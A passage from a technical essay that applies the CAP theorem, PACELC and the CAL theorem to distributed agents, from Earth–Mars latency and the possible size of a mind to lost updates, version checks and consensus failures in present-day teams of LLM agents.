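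The difference between Facebook and SimpleDB is probably due in part to what was being read. Wada's program kept reading a record that was never more than a few seconds old, and nearly a tenth of its weak reads were stale. Most of what people look at on Facebook has presumably not changed in the last second. For reads at random times, the share that are stale is roughly the rate of change multiplied by the time a change takes to arrive. If East changes the offer once an hour and its message takes 28 milliseconds, about 8 in a million reads of West's copy are stale.

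But reads don't always come at random times. The news that makes East withdraw the offer may also make customers hurry to sign it. The average would then understate West's risk when a mistake would do the most harm.

Facebook strengthened its weak guarantee despite the low rate. *FlightTracker* (Shi, Pruett and colleagues) describes a system that makes sure users can see their own changes across two kinds of cache, three indexes and two database technologies. The system also exposed hidden bugs in the older protocols.

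### Comparing the two

Counting partitions and delays separately is hard because software usually infers a partition when a reply misses a time limit, and that limit, as Borrill points out, is a guess. The operators of one message-queueing system saw fewer partitions after they raised the limit to two minutes. Raising a limit from 3 seconds to 15 stopped a pair of Elasticsearch servers from sometimes starting up as two separate masters. A machine can also pause for seconds or even minutes to free memory, and other machines may treat it as failed in the meantime.

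Stonebraker warned against treating a slow machine as a dead one. Machines are usually slow because they are overloaded, and if one is removed, the others must do its work and the work of recovery.

Suppose, though, that broken links and delay can be told apart, and that West consults East 1,000 times a day, waiting 56 milliseconds each time. West then waits 56 seconds a day, or about 5.7 hours a year. Spanner's availability allows about five minutes a year for outages of every kind. Even if partitions stopped West for all of that time, West would lose about 65 times as much to delay. On this measure, Abadi is right that delay matters more.

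Yet the 5.7 hours of delay come in pieces too short for any customer to notice, while the five minutes may come all at once. If each second of waiting costs the agent one cent, a year's delay costs 204 dollars. If West also suffers one partition every two years, partitions cost more than delay when the average partition does more than 409 dollars of damage. GitHub's five hours of repairs and Twilio's refunds must have cost far more than that. An agent that makes many small, reversible decisions should therefore worry mostly about delay, while one that looks after a dam should worry about partitions, however rare they are.

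The owner of an agent can also do more about partitions than about delay. Extra network routes make partitions rarer, as they do for Spanner on Google's network, and testing the repair code limits the harm from those that still occur. A round trip takes a fixed minimum time, so designers can only reduce the number of decisions that wait for one.

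## How does the answer change as an agent grows?

A thousand checks a day between London and New York take West less than a minute in total. If one of the sites were on Mars, a single check could take three quarters of an hour. The agent would still have to choose between answering at once and agreeing first, but agreement would take nearly 50,000 times as long. Neither the CAP theorem nor the PACELC rule has a term for distance, so we can't use either to work out when a spread-out agent has become too slow to act as a single agent.

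### Delay in place of partition

Lee, Bateni and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem*, replaced the P in CAP with L, for latency, and named the result the CAL theorem. It describes systems in which every request and every change gets a timestamp from the clock of the site where it comes in, and every site handles them in the order of their stamps. If East and West are the only sites, four lengths of time describe what happens at West:

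| Quantity | Meaning at West |
|---|---|
| Apparent latency, *L* | The longest gap between the stamp on one of East's changes and the time on West's clock when the change arrives |
| Inconsistency, *C* | How much later a change by East counts at West than at East |
| Unavailability, *A* | The longest gap between the stamp on a customer's request and the moment when West reads its record to answer |
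| Processing offset, *O* | The longest time for which West holds back a change of its own, so as not to process it ahead of one with an earlier stamp |

West can measure *L* but can't break it down. *L* includes the network delay, East's computing time, any time East held the change back, and the difference between the two clocks. If East's clock is five milliseconds slow, its timestamps are five milliseconds too early, and its messages seem to take five milliseconds longer to arrive.

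Suppose a customer asks West at noon whether the offer stands, and *C* is zero. West's answer has to reflect every change stamped noon or earlier. In the worst case East stamped a change at exactly noon, and that change reaches West at noon plus *L*. West might miss it by answering any sooner, so West has to wait for *L*. Now suppose that *C* is 10 milliseconds. A change that East made less than 10 milliseconds before noon doesn't count at West until after noon, so West can ignore it. The latest change that matters left East 10 milliseconds earlier than before, and it arrives 10 milliseconds earlier too. West therefore waits for *L* − *C*, unless its own offset is longer:

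*A* = max(*L* − *C*, *O*)

With more sites, West waits for whichever of them has the largest *L* − *C*.

With a delay of 28 milliseconds, perfect clocks and no offsets, West must wait 28 milliseconds per answer for full agreement. Letting its answers lag by 10 milliseconds cuts the wait to 18, and letting them lag by 28 removes it. The wait for full agreement is 28 milliseconds rather than the 56 of a round trip because East sends its changes without being asked, as in Attiya and Welch's protocol with instant writes.

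If the link breaks, *L* is infinite. *L* − *C* is then finite only if *C* is also infinite, so West either waits forever or lets its copy fall behind without limit. The CAP theorem is this special case of CAL.

The formula gives a worst case. If messages arrive in order and West already has one from East with a later stamp, nothing earlier is missing and West can answer at once. The formula also applies only to systems that rely on timestamps, whereas Gilbert and Lynch's proof covers every algorithm. And zero inconsistency is a little weaker here than linearizability, because the sites agree on the order of the stamps, which can differ from the real order if the clocks are inaccurate.

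The offset *O* can stop an agent altogether. On an online bulletin board it is zero, because a site can publish its user's message without having read everyone else's. But suppose that any decision at either site may depend on every decision that the other site has made up to the same moment. If *C* is zero and the network delay is *d*, each site has to hold its own decision back until the other's has arrived:

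*O*<sub>West</sub> ≥ *O*<sub>East</sub> + *d*

*O*<sub>East</sub> ≥ *O*<sub>West</sub> + *d*

Together these give *O*<sub>West</sub> ≥ *O*<sub>West</sub> + 2*d*, which no finite number satisfies. Lee, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems*, conclude that every site would wait forever. The sites can go ahead if each may use slightly old information about the other, with lags that together exceed the round trip, or if the programmer knows that some decisions don't depend on others. Lee and colleagues consider the second the less pessimistic way to calculate. So even in one building, an agent whose parts all had to know one another's present decisions before making their own would never decide anything. As an agent grows, its parts have to use older information about one another.

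### From one building to Mars

The next table gives the shortest delays physics allows, with light travelling through glass fibre on Earth and through empty space beyond it. A processor step is a billionth of a second. The last column assumes that one site makes each change and waits for the other to confirm it before starting the next.

| Where East and West are | One-way delay | Processor steps in that time | Updates per day, each waiting for the last |
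|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres apart in one data centre | 0.5 microseconds | 500 | 86 billion |
| Opposite sides of the Earth | 0.1 seconds | 100 million | 432,000 |
| Earth and the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 1.3 billion | 34,000 |
| Earth and Mars, at its nearest | 3.1 minutes | 190 billion | 231 |
| Earth and Mars, at its farthest | 22 minutes | 1.3 trillion | 32 |

The limit in the last column applies only to changes that depend on one another. One message to Mars can carry a million unrelated changes. Sites that take turns can make twice as many dependent changes as the column shows, because the message that confirms one change can also contain the next. If East makes all the changes without waiting for West, the limit no longer applies, but West then has no part in deciding them.

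Distance therefore limits how much back-and-forth an agent can fit into a day. Suppose East and West each have information the other lacks, so they need a hundred rounds of proposal and reply to work out a plan. However fast the sites think between messages, the messages spend a total of 20 seconds in transit if the sites are on opposite sides of the Earth, a little over four minutes if they are on the Earth and the Moon, and three days if they are on the Earth and Mars at its farthest.

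At these distances, it also becomes unclear which of two events came first. Lee and colleagues note that light needs about 32 milliseconds to get from London to Singapore. If two events in those cities happen closer together than that, neither could have influenced the other, and observers moving at different speeds may disagree about their order. With Mars at its farthest, the same is true of events up to 22 minutes apart. If East withdraws the offer on Earth at noon and West signs it on Mars at 12:10, the signature would come first for a fast enough traveller. Timestamps settle the order by convention, and under that convention West signed too late. Causal consistency needs no such convention, because all observers agree on which events could have influenced which.

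### When a slow link is a broken one

Lee and colleagues suggest treating a partition as a delay so long that the system gives up communicating, with each application deciding how long that is. For an agent, the natural limit is the act's deadline. As in Kleppmann's framework, a link then counts as cut for a particular act if news from the other site can't arrive before then.

Suppose West runs a station on Mars. If an air valve fails and West has five minutes to shut it, the link to Earth is always partitioned for that decision, because getting an answer from East takes more than six minutes even when the planets are nearest. For a decision due next week, the link is always connected. For a decision due in 20 minutes, it is connected only while Mars is within about 180 million kilometres, so the same link can be partitioned in some months and not in others.

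If East sends its news without being asked, the CAL formula gives the best West can do. With Mars at its farthest, *L* is 22 minutes. If West waits the full five minutes it has, *C* is 17 minutes, so it can act on what East knew 17 minutes before the valve failed. If it acts at once, it has to rely on what East knew 22 minutes before the failure. Waiting helps only if East did something relevant between those two times, and that possibility seems unlikely to justify losing more air.

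Lee and colleagues give two examples from driving in which long delays call for opposite choices. When driverless cars use software to share a crossroads, they must all agree on which may enter before any does. If messages are slow, the cars should wait, since they lose only a few seconds. But in a car with both a brake pedal and a camera system that can brake for the driver, the pedal must work at once, even if the camera system hasn't yet reported what it saw, because braking late can kill somebody.

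*Maxwait* describes a way to write such choices into a program. A site processes an event once it has heard from every other site up to the event's timestamp, or once a chosen waiting time runs out. If a message arrives after that, the program detects that it is late and runs the designer's repair code. Sometimes the wait should be unlimited. Before take-off, flight attendants arm an aircraft's doors so that an emergency slide inflates if anyone opens one. A program that controls a door remotely should never disarm and open it until the camera confirms that a ramp is outside, however long that takes. An agent could likewise set a separate limit for each kind of decision, so that West waits five minutes for advice about a valve but indefinitely before selling the station.

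Mars also provides a real example of a predictable partition. Roughly every 26 months it passes behind the Sun, which disrupts radio signals between Mars and Earth for about two weeks. Both sites know the dates years ahead, so neither has to infer from silence that the link is down. They can postpone decisions that can wait two weeks and agree beforehand which site will make the others. But West still can't know what East decides during the partition, so the CAP theorem still applies. A relay spacecraft far to one side of the Sun could keep the link open over a somewhat longer path.

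### How large can one mind be?

Several writers have fixed the speed of thought and asked how far a mind could extend, rather than fixing the distance and asking what an agent can do. The futurist Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, considered computers up to the size of planets and beyond, which enthusiasts call Jupiter brains. (He isn't the Sandberg who wrote the report on shared memory with Lipton.) On his account, the important quantity is the ratio of the signal delay to the time that one step of local processing takes. When the ratio is large, each part completes many steps while it waits for the others.

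His later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* works this out for a sphere of radius *R*. A signal travelling at the speed of light, *c*, takes up to 2*R*/*c* to cross it. In the human brain, delays run from a few milliseconds to 100, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the ratio of delay to step time lies between 0.1 and 10. For a computer chip it is about 0.3. To keep the ratio near 1, a larger system needs steps as long as its crossing time. A planet-sized computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres could then take 25 steps a second. With steps of a nanosecond, the radius could be no more than 15 centimetres, or half that if each signal needs a reply.

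In 1999 Sandberg also estimated that a software mind like ours, running at normal speed, could spread over about 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the Earth's diameter, before delays slowed it down. He based this on the few hundred milliseconds over which a human mind acts as a whole. A mind that thinks at our speed could therefore span a planet, but one that thinks a million times faster would have to be far smaller.

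Heat has the opposite effect. A computer that cools itself only by radiating from its surface has to stay small if it runs hot. In the blog post's example, a design slowed to 3 per cent of its full speed produces a thousandth of the heat and can grow from a radius of 470 metres to 470 kilometres. Each step takes about 32 times as long, so each region that can work in step also becomes 32 times as wide. But the whole computer is a thousand times as wide, so it contains about 32,000 times as many such regions. Slowing a computer down in order to enlarge it increases its total computing but makes it less unified.

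*Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (Sendall, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to derive a limit on consciousness. It considers theories on which a mind is unified only if its parts can influence one another back and forth within a short window. If the longest round trip exceeds the window, these theories imply that the unity ends, even though every part still works. Sendall calls this a coherence timeout. For windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds, the largest possible mind would be between 10,000 and 100,000 kilometres across. A link that is too slow or loses too many messages counts as a boundary, which makes it a cut relative to a deadline, here the window. The extreme case is a mind falling into a black hole. While the mind is only partly inside, messages can go in but no reply can come out, so the partition is one-way. Once all of it is inside,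 its parts can exchange signals again and its unity can return.

Bennett's preprint *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (2026), which has not been through peer review, starts from a stricter requirement named Chord. The physical facts that make up a moment of experience must all hold at a single instant, like the notes of a chord, and the places where they hold must exchange signals in both directions within the window. The alternative, Arpeggio, requires only that each fact holds at some time during the window. If Chord is right, a round trip over any necessary link has to fit into the window *θ*, so a link can be at most *vθ*/2 long, where *v* is the speed of the signals. The diameter *D* of the whole then obeys

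*D* ≤ *κvθ*

where *κ* is half the number of links on the longest route a message has to take. If every place exchanges signals directly with every other, there is one link and *κ* is 1/2. If they all go through a hub, there are two and *κ* is 1. With signals at 10 metres a second and a window of 20 milliseconds, a mind organised around a hub could be 20 centimetres across, roughly the size of a human brain. With signals at the speed of light and a window of 100 milliseconds, it could be 30,000 kilometres across, the same figure that Sandberg reached.

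Lengthening the window helps only to a point, because Bennett argues that it has to be long enough for the exchange but generally can't outlast the facts it is supposed to hold together. By this reasoning, Earth and Mars might share a standing plan that lasts for months, but not the sound of a bell. An ant colony shows that size matters little by itself. If news crosses a ten-metre colony at a centimetre a second, it takes about 17 minutes, which is within the range of signal delays between Earth and Mars. Bennett therefore rules out a single mind made of fast events in the ants' separate brains, and doubts one made of slower facts such as scent trails. A data centre easily meets the size requirement but may fail the other half of Chord, because only a fraction of its state may be active at any instant.

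The bound is only as strong as its assumptions. Bennett supports Chord with evidence that brain areas synchronise when people consciously see something, but grants that this doesn't prove it. In the preprint's computer simulation, unity collapses at about the predicted sizes. But the simulation counts a moment as unified only if the required exchanges finish in time, so it tests the arithmetic and not the theory. The factor *κ* also means that a chain of 200 links could be 100 times as long as the hub design, and a message from one end would need 100 windows to reach the other. Under the formula, this still counts as one moment as long as only neighbours need to exchange signals. The maximum size of a mind therefore depends mainly on which parts must be in contact according to the theory.

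Signals take longer to cross larger primate brains, but the delay grows much more slowly than brain mass. Bennett reanalysed published measurements of the corpus callosum in 15 primates whose brains differed in mass by a factor of 148, and the estimated time for a signal to cross between the hemispheres differed by a factor of only about three. An agent that spreads from the Earth to the Moon can't offset the added distance with faster signals, because its signals already travel at the greatest possible speed.

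Even if these limits are right, they apply to experience, not coherence. Spanner keeps its replicas consistent across continents, and no one thinks it is conscious. An agent far too large to have one experience could still keep a single linearizable record of its promises if it accepted the added latency.

### Slowing down, splitting up or staying small

Most predictions about very large minds describe one of three outcomes, each corresponding to a term in the CAL formula. The mind can accept a larger *A* and slow down, accept a larger *C* and let its parts diverge, or keep *L* small by not growing.

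Sandberg describes a slow mind, a software being whose processes are so far apart that it has to slow its subjective time to keep them in step. A being that normally takes a tenth of a second to act as a whole would think at least 13 times more slowly if it were stretched between the Earth and the Moon. Between the Earth and Mars, it would need 5 to 37 years to think one day's thoughts. It would stay coherent, but it would be too slow to deal with a problem like a leaking valve.

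Henson, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, expects minds and societies to stay small. He assumes that people will one day run as software and compete to think faster, perhaps a million times faster than now. At that speed, two people would have to be within 300 metres of each other to keep the pauses in their conversation to two seconds as they experience them. He imagines 28 million people in a sphere of that diameter, cooled by the deep ocean. Each further tenfold increase in speed would cut the number a hundredfold.

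The 300 metres is correct, but some of Henson's larger figures are not. He gives the wait for a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit as 2,169 years of subjective time, and uses this to argue that no single political community could span such a distance. Light takes about 33 minutes to make that round trip, which is 63 subjective years at a million-fold speed-up. That is still too long for a conversation, but it is a much weaker argument against a community, which may outlast its members.

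*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives competition as another reason to stay compact. An agent that has to respond faster than its rivals can use only the computing power close enough to contribute in time. If an answer is due within a second, only machines within 150,000 kilometres can receive the question and reply, however many others the agent owns.

An agent's need for energy may make it hard to stay small. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting about how astronomers might detect enormous computers powered by a star or by the hot gas around a giant black hole. The machines would orbit as a swarm, because a solid shell would be unstable. Communication delays would be about ten minutes around a star like the Sun and could run from days to years around a giant black hole. The participants thought that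 delay might matter more than power in determining whether the swarm was one mind or "a looser federation of sub-minds".

By their own figures, the two are hard to separate, because a machine that runs at about room temperature must stay far from a bright source. Around the quiet black hole at the centre of our galaxy, it could orbit at about 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and a message would take 28 hours to cross the swarm. Around a smaller black hole that was swallowing gas at its maximum rate, it would have to stay about a parsec away, or 3.3 light years. That swarm would have vastly more power, but a question and its answer would take 13 years to cross it. Builders could choose to run a swarm hotter and closer in, down to the distance at which its parts melt. But at a given temperature, moving to a brighter source gives a mind more energy and makes it less unified.

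The blogger scijones is one of the few people to apply PACELC directly to a mind, in *thinking about parallel computing for thinking*. Scijones starts from Soar, a program for modelling human thought that makes its decisions one at a time on a single processor core, and asks whether a swarm could escape that bottleneck. Scijones answers that a hive mind could split up and act quickly, as long as some repair process later brought its parts to agree on what had happened. On this view, eventual consistency makes the swarm one mind and not just a complicated system.

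Eventual consistency seems too weak for that job, at least over long distances. Lee and colleagues remark that an eventually consistent system may never be consistent, because its copies have to match only once changes stop, which may never happen. A swarm whose parts had contradicted each other for a thousand years could still count as eventually consistent. The inconsistency *C* is a better measure because it quantifies how far behind each part is.

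### How much can stay local

A large mind must either slow down or fall apart only if most of its thinking depends on distant parts, which Sandberg doubts. People react quickly although their brains as a whole are slow, because low-level systems handle most tasks on their own and slower, higher ones intervene only when necessary. He conjectures that a mind could have many more such levels, with the highest spread over great distances and very slow. In his later post, he makes the same point about a civilisation of very fast minds. The universe might seem to move at a comfortable pace to the civilisation as a whole, even though it seems frozen to each member.

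How much has to stay local depends on the distance. Suppose a decision takes a tenth of a second and a share *f* of decisions also needs a round trip of 2*d* seconds. The average decision then takes 0.1 + 2*df* seconds, so the agent keeps at least half its speed as long as *f* is no more than 0.1/(2*d*). The middle column of the next table gives the largest such share. The last column is for agents that don't wait. It assumes that each site changes a shared record about once an hour, at random times, and gives the share of changes that cross with one from the other site, each made without knowledge of the other.

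| Where East and West are | Decisions that can wait for the other site | Changes that cross, if the sites don't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of the Earth | 1 in 2 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Earth and the Moon | 1 in 26 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Earth and Mars, at its nearest | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 10 |
| Earth and Mars, at its farthest | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 2 |

An agent on Earth, then, can do nearly everything that databases do. It can check often, or skip the checks and repair the occasional conflict. An agent spread across Earth and Mars can do neither with a record that both sites change every hour, because checks would take up nearly all its time and skipping them would make repairs a routine part of its work.

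The middle column is too pessimistic if the agent has something else to do while it waits. As a reader commented on Henson's essay, Magellan's backers didn't sit idle for three years until his ship came home, and a fast mind could likewise run a thousand projects at once. The agent would get more done that way, but the decision that has to wait would still come 44 minutes late. The last column depends on the shared record changing every hour. If it changes once a year, then even with Mars at its farthest, only about one change in 12,000 overlaps with another. Divided authority and updates that can arrive in any order reduce the conflicts further.

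So the reply holds for most of what an agent does, since most decisions concern things close to one site. But it doesn't show that a large agent will notice when its sites disagree. Sandberg mentions, as evidence that unity can survive internal delay, that the conscious mind feels unitary even after surgeons have cut the corpus callosum. But TJ, the patient who could locate a touch on either hand but not point to it with the other hand, didn't notice anything missing. A spread-out agent might similarly believe that its sites agree because each site finds nothing wrong with its own records.

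The reply is weakest for the few things that an agent can't leave to its separate sites, such as its only truck, or a goal that every site serves and any site may revise. A swarm a parsec from its black hole could serve one goal coherently if it revised the goal once in a thousand years, because word of a change and the replies would take only 13 years. If each site could revise the goal every year, a site could send about a dozen more revisions before confirming that the others had received its first.

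## What happens in teams of AI agents today?

No agent yet spans two planets, but companies already run teams of AI agents that work on one task and share its files. Each agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to choose its next action. Mieczkowski and colleagues, who compared these teams with distributed systems, have also tested them, as have several other groups since late 2025. None of these experiments cut the links between agents, and the network delay, where measured, was a fraction of a second. The agents still contradicted one another, often because of how long they take to choose each action.

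### A change that nobody saw

Suppose two such agents, East and West, run on neighbouring machines and both have to update the same price list. Each reads the file, spends half a minute having its model write a new version, and saves the result.

| Time | Event | The file now contains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | East reads the file | Pens 10, paper 20 |
| 5 s | West reads the file | Pens 10, paper 20 |
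| 30 s | East saves its version, with a new price for pens | Pens 12, paper 20 |
| 35 s | West saves its version, with a new price for paper | Pens 10, paper 25 |

East's new price has vanished, and neither agent got an error message. Database engineers call this a lost update. The network worked correctly. Each read returned the current file, and each save took effect at once. The history is linearizable, because linearizability treats every read and write separately. Linearizability is the CAP theorem's standard for consistency, so a file store that met that standard perfectly would still have lost East's change. The agents needed serializability, with each agent's read and save grouped as one transaction.

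*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) measured both delays for a team of coding agents. A change reached the other agents in a median of 50 milliseconds, while the jobs took 36 to 93 seconds on average, or 700 to 1,900 times as long. Each job included several agents' turns, so a single turn was shorter than that. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) timed single turns by giving the same problems to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 and recording how long each took per round.

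| Type of problem | Fastest model | Middle model | Slowest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1.3 s | 4.4 s | 15.2 s |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 2.5 s | 5.8 s | 45.0 s |
| Competition mathematics | 5.8 s | 29.4 s | 370.6 s |

Even the shortest of these times is 23 times as long as the minimum round trip between London and New York. Lee and colleagues count computing time as part of apparent latency, and in these teams nearly all of the apparent latency is computing time.

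The risk of a lost update grows with the time between reading and saving. If teammates change a file once every ten minutes on average, at random moments, an agent that saves the file 30 seconds after reading it has about a one in 20 chance of overwriting a change it never saw. If thinking took no time and only the 50-millisecond delay remained, the chance would be one in 12,000.

Faster models would not help much. If every agent thought ten times as fast, the others would have a tenth of the time to interfere with each turn, but they would also save files ten times as often. Faster thinking would make communication delays matter at shorter distances. With half-minute turns, a round-trip message at the speed of light takes as long as a turn when the sites are 4.5 million kilometres apart, nearly 12 times the distance to the Moon. With three-second turns, that distance falls to 450,000 kilometres,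 a little beyond the Moon.

### Assigned work and self-organised work

The simplest protection is to let only one agent change each file, much as an agent that expects a communication cut might divide authority in advance. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared teams whose subtasks they had assigned beforehand with teams whose members chose their own subtasks and messaged one another to coordinate. Each team consisted of one to five copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2) and worked on a coding job with 20 subtasks. The jobs ranged from those with 18 independent subtasks to those in which 16 subtasks depended on one another.

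Amdahl's law limits what a team can gain even if coordination costs nothing. If a share *p* of the work can go on in parallel, *s* agents can finish at most

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast as one. The researchers put *p* at 0.9 for the most divisible jobs and 0.2 for the least, so five agents could be at most 3.6 times as fast on the former and 1.2 times on the latter. The teams did worse than that, especially when they organised themselves.

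| Median result | Researchers assigned the subtasks | Agents chose their own |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent alone | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra time the slowest agent took in a round, compared with the average | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

The self-organised teams were typically slower than a single agent. Their members silently overwrote each other when editing the same file at the same time, replaced teammates' earlier files, and started writing functions whose dependencies didn't exist yet. They also sent more messages and had more rounds in which an agent talked but finished nothing. The experiment can't show how much of the slowdown came from conflicts rather than talking, because assigning tasks removed most of both.

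Assignment also has a drawback, shown in the last row. If one agent is slow, the others can't take over its work, so they wait. Splitting a job can also be inefficient when its parts depend on one another. On the least divisible jobs, assigned teams were 1.13 times as fast as one agent but used 5.83 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write and that users pay for.

The researchers knew in advance which subtasks depended on which. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that this is often impossible with agents, because their plans take shape as they work. An agent may discover only halfway through the job which files it has to change.

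### Checking before saving

If nobody can divide the files in advance, the team can check each change as it arrives. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system that gives every file a version number. In the price-list example, both agents would read version 1, and East's save would turn it into version 2. When West tried to save a change based on version 1, STORM would reject it and send West the current file and a list of the changes. West could then add its paper price to the current version. STORM also briefly reserves the file for West, because otherwise two agents could keep causing each other's saves to be rejected.

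Checking only the file an agent wants to save can miss conflicts between files. *Position* (2026), which argues that many failures of agent teams are ordinary concurrency problems, describes one agent renaming a function in a shared file while another writes code that relies on the old name. The agents save different files, so neither overwrites the other's work, but the program no longer works. STORM can catch this as well, because it checks everything the agent has read.

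The check has to happen where the version numbers are kept, so an agent that loses contact with that place faces the choice in the CAP theorem. It must either wait or save a change that nobody has checked. While the link works, a round trip of 56 milliseconds adds only 0.2 per cent to a half-minute turn. A rejection adds much more time, because the agent has to think again.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, measured that cost. Khan calls the underlying fault stale generation, and defines it by the order of three events:

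agent *i* reads a record < agent *j* changes the record < agent *i* commits its work

where *j*'s value also differs from the one *i* read. In one example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. In the meantime the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent books a flight for the wrong date. Here a version check would have to come before the booking, because nobody can cancel a flight by rejecting a change to a file. Even a check just before the act leaves a gap in which news may be on its way. Checking can therefore take thinking time out of the problem, but not the network delay.

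Khan tested GPT-4o on three kinds of task and found stale generation in 1, 35 and 100 per cent of sessions. Khan designed the tasks at both extremes to produce those results, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the fault is. A stale value never changed the decision of an agent that worked independently, but it always changed the decision of one that assessed something. The fault also occurs outside laboratories. Khan started from an open bug report and reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from the Chinese company ByteDance.

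Rejecting stale work added about 8 per cent to the tokens used in one kind of task, and Khan detected no increase in the others. Locks added more, raising token use to as much as 1.6 times the original with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a lock, an agent reserves the record before it starts to think, and other agents that need the record have to wait. Khan concludes that the penalty is much smaller than people usually assume.

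*CoAgent* is less optimistic about both methods. Agents tend to read far more than they need, so most overlaps between them don't matter. If an agent has read a log file and a teammate then adds a line to it, a strict check would make the agent start again unnecessarily. *CoAgent* instead lets the model decide whether the change affects its plan and redo only the steps that relied on the old value. This should save a lot of thinking, but unlike a version check, it can fail if the model misjudges the change.

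### Letting every change merge

Pugachev's team of agents avoids both locks and rejections. The agents edit copies of one document, using a data structure that can merge changes in any order, as with the two sites' lists of customers who had failed to pay. Pugachev ran the team 600 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six small web programs. In half the runs, up to five agents worked in parallel, and in the other half the work was done in sequence.

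The copies always ended up identical, and no merge ever failed. But when Pugachev inspected 60 of the runs by hand, an estimated 5 to 10 per cent contained contradictions in the code, such as two declarations of the same thing. (The paper also gives 20 per cent for simple tasks and 80 per cent for complex ones. These can't be rates if the overall estimate is right, so they may be each group's share of the conflicts.) Eventual consistency requires only that the copies end up matching, so it doesn't prevent such contradictions.

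Working in parallel made the teams 13 per cent slower on average. Results ranged from 21 per cent faster on a noughts-and-crosses game to 39 per cent slower on a program that animates algorithms. Where the parallel teams were slowest, they had also written 82 to 189 per cent more code, so the extra time may have little to do with coordination. A language model graded the code, with no human check, and scored the parallel teams' programs higher on performance and lower on code quality.

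One part of the design depends on the network delay. Before starting on a piece of the program, an agent writes its name against it, waits 50 milliseconds and looks again. If its own name is still there, it goes ahead. Pugachev sketches a proof that two agents can never win the same piece, but the proof assumes that all copies agree by the second look. Since 50 milliseconds is the median delay, about half of all changes take longer. Suppose a message takes 100 milliseconds:

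1. East claims a piece at 0 milliseconds, and West claims it at 10.
2. East looks again at 50 milliseconds and finds its own name, because West's claim is still on its way.
3. West looks again at 60 milliseconds and also finds its own name.
4. Both do the work, and afterwards all copies settle on one of the two names.

As with the two claims on one truck, two agents can claim the same task if each writes its claim and reads the record in less time than a message takes to pass between them. Elsewhere Pugachev reports synchronisation in under 10 milliseconds in the test set-up, so this may never have happened there. Waiting a full second would lengthen these jobs by only 1 to 3 per cent and make double claims rare, though no wait can rule them out if delay has no known limit. Double claims also do little harm here, since two agents that write the same piece of code only waste effort. An agent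 with one truck to promise would need the longer wait much more.

### Agreeing on one answer

Merging doesn't help when a team has to settle on a single answer. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could agree on a number. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round it announces a number to all the others, with a short justification, and votes on whether to stop. The group succeeds if two thirds vote to stop, all the agents hold the same number, and that number was one of the starting ones. It fails if it hasn't reached a decision after 50 rounds. No agent has any reason to prefer one number to another, and the simulated network delivers every message in every round.

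With no saboteurs present, only 41.6 per cent of the 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 46.6 per cent for groups of four and 33.3 per cent for groups of 16. Most failures were timeouts, so the groups usually reached no answer rather than a wrong one. A majority system fails in the same way during a partition, but here every link was working. An ordinary program would succeed every time if each copy adopted the smallest number announced and then voted to stop. The agents had not agreed on such a rule in advance and didn't reliably find one.

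The result may not hold for stronger models. Both models in the study, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, are small, and the larger one succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs, against 15.8 per cent for the smaller. The larger model's success rate fell from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent when its instructions mentioned that malicious agents might be present, although there were none.

Majority voting has a further weakness when voters can change their minds. In a database, the overlap between majorities keeps an accepted value safe, but the majority answer among agents can change after a vote. Ruan and colleagues give an example in which three agents working on a mathematical problem first answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading one another's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13. The majority has moved from 17 to 13, the correct answer, so a system that stopped after the first vote would have been wrong.

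The Aegean protocol accepts an answer only if enough agents give it for a set number of rounds in a row. When three agents solved school mathematics problems, accepting an answer after one round gave 85 per cent accuracy, and requiring two rounds gave about 98 per cent. Requiring more rounds added time but did not improve accuracy. Aegean also stops as soon as enough agents agree, without waiting for the slowest. It was 1.2 to 20 times faster on average than systems that always waited for every agent, and its accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower.

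Ruan and colleagues prove that Aegean's answers never get worse from one round to the next, but the proof assumes that an agent which reads several solutions produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their test doesn't fully support this assumption. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 3 to 54.4 per cent on a set of competition problems after reading solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which got 70 per cent right. Under the assumption, it should have reached at least 70 per cent.

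Aegean treats an agent that crashes, loses its connection or never finishes thinking as the same kind of failure, and carries on as long as a majority responds. This makes sense because the other agents can't tell the three cases apart while they wait, but it makes the time limit hard to choose. A limit long enough for the model that took 370.6 seconds would leave the team waiting more than six minutes for a crashed one, while a one-minute limit would sometimes count a working model as failed just because the problem was hard.

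### CAP by analogy only

Some papers on language models apply the theorem's vocabulary to other problems. Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, considers questions that don't contain enough information to determine the answer. Suppose one student has better marks, another has greater financial need, and a user asks a model who should get a scholarship. Venugopal conjectures that no reply to such a question can be strictly correct, free of bias and decisive at once. A model that asks for the selection criteria resembles a database that refuses a request during a partition.

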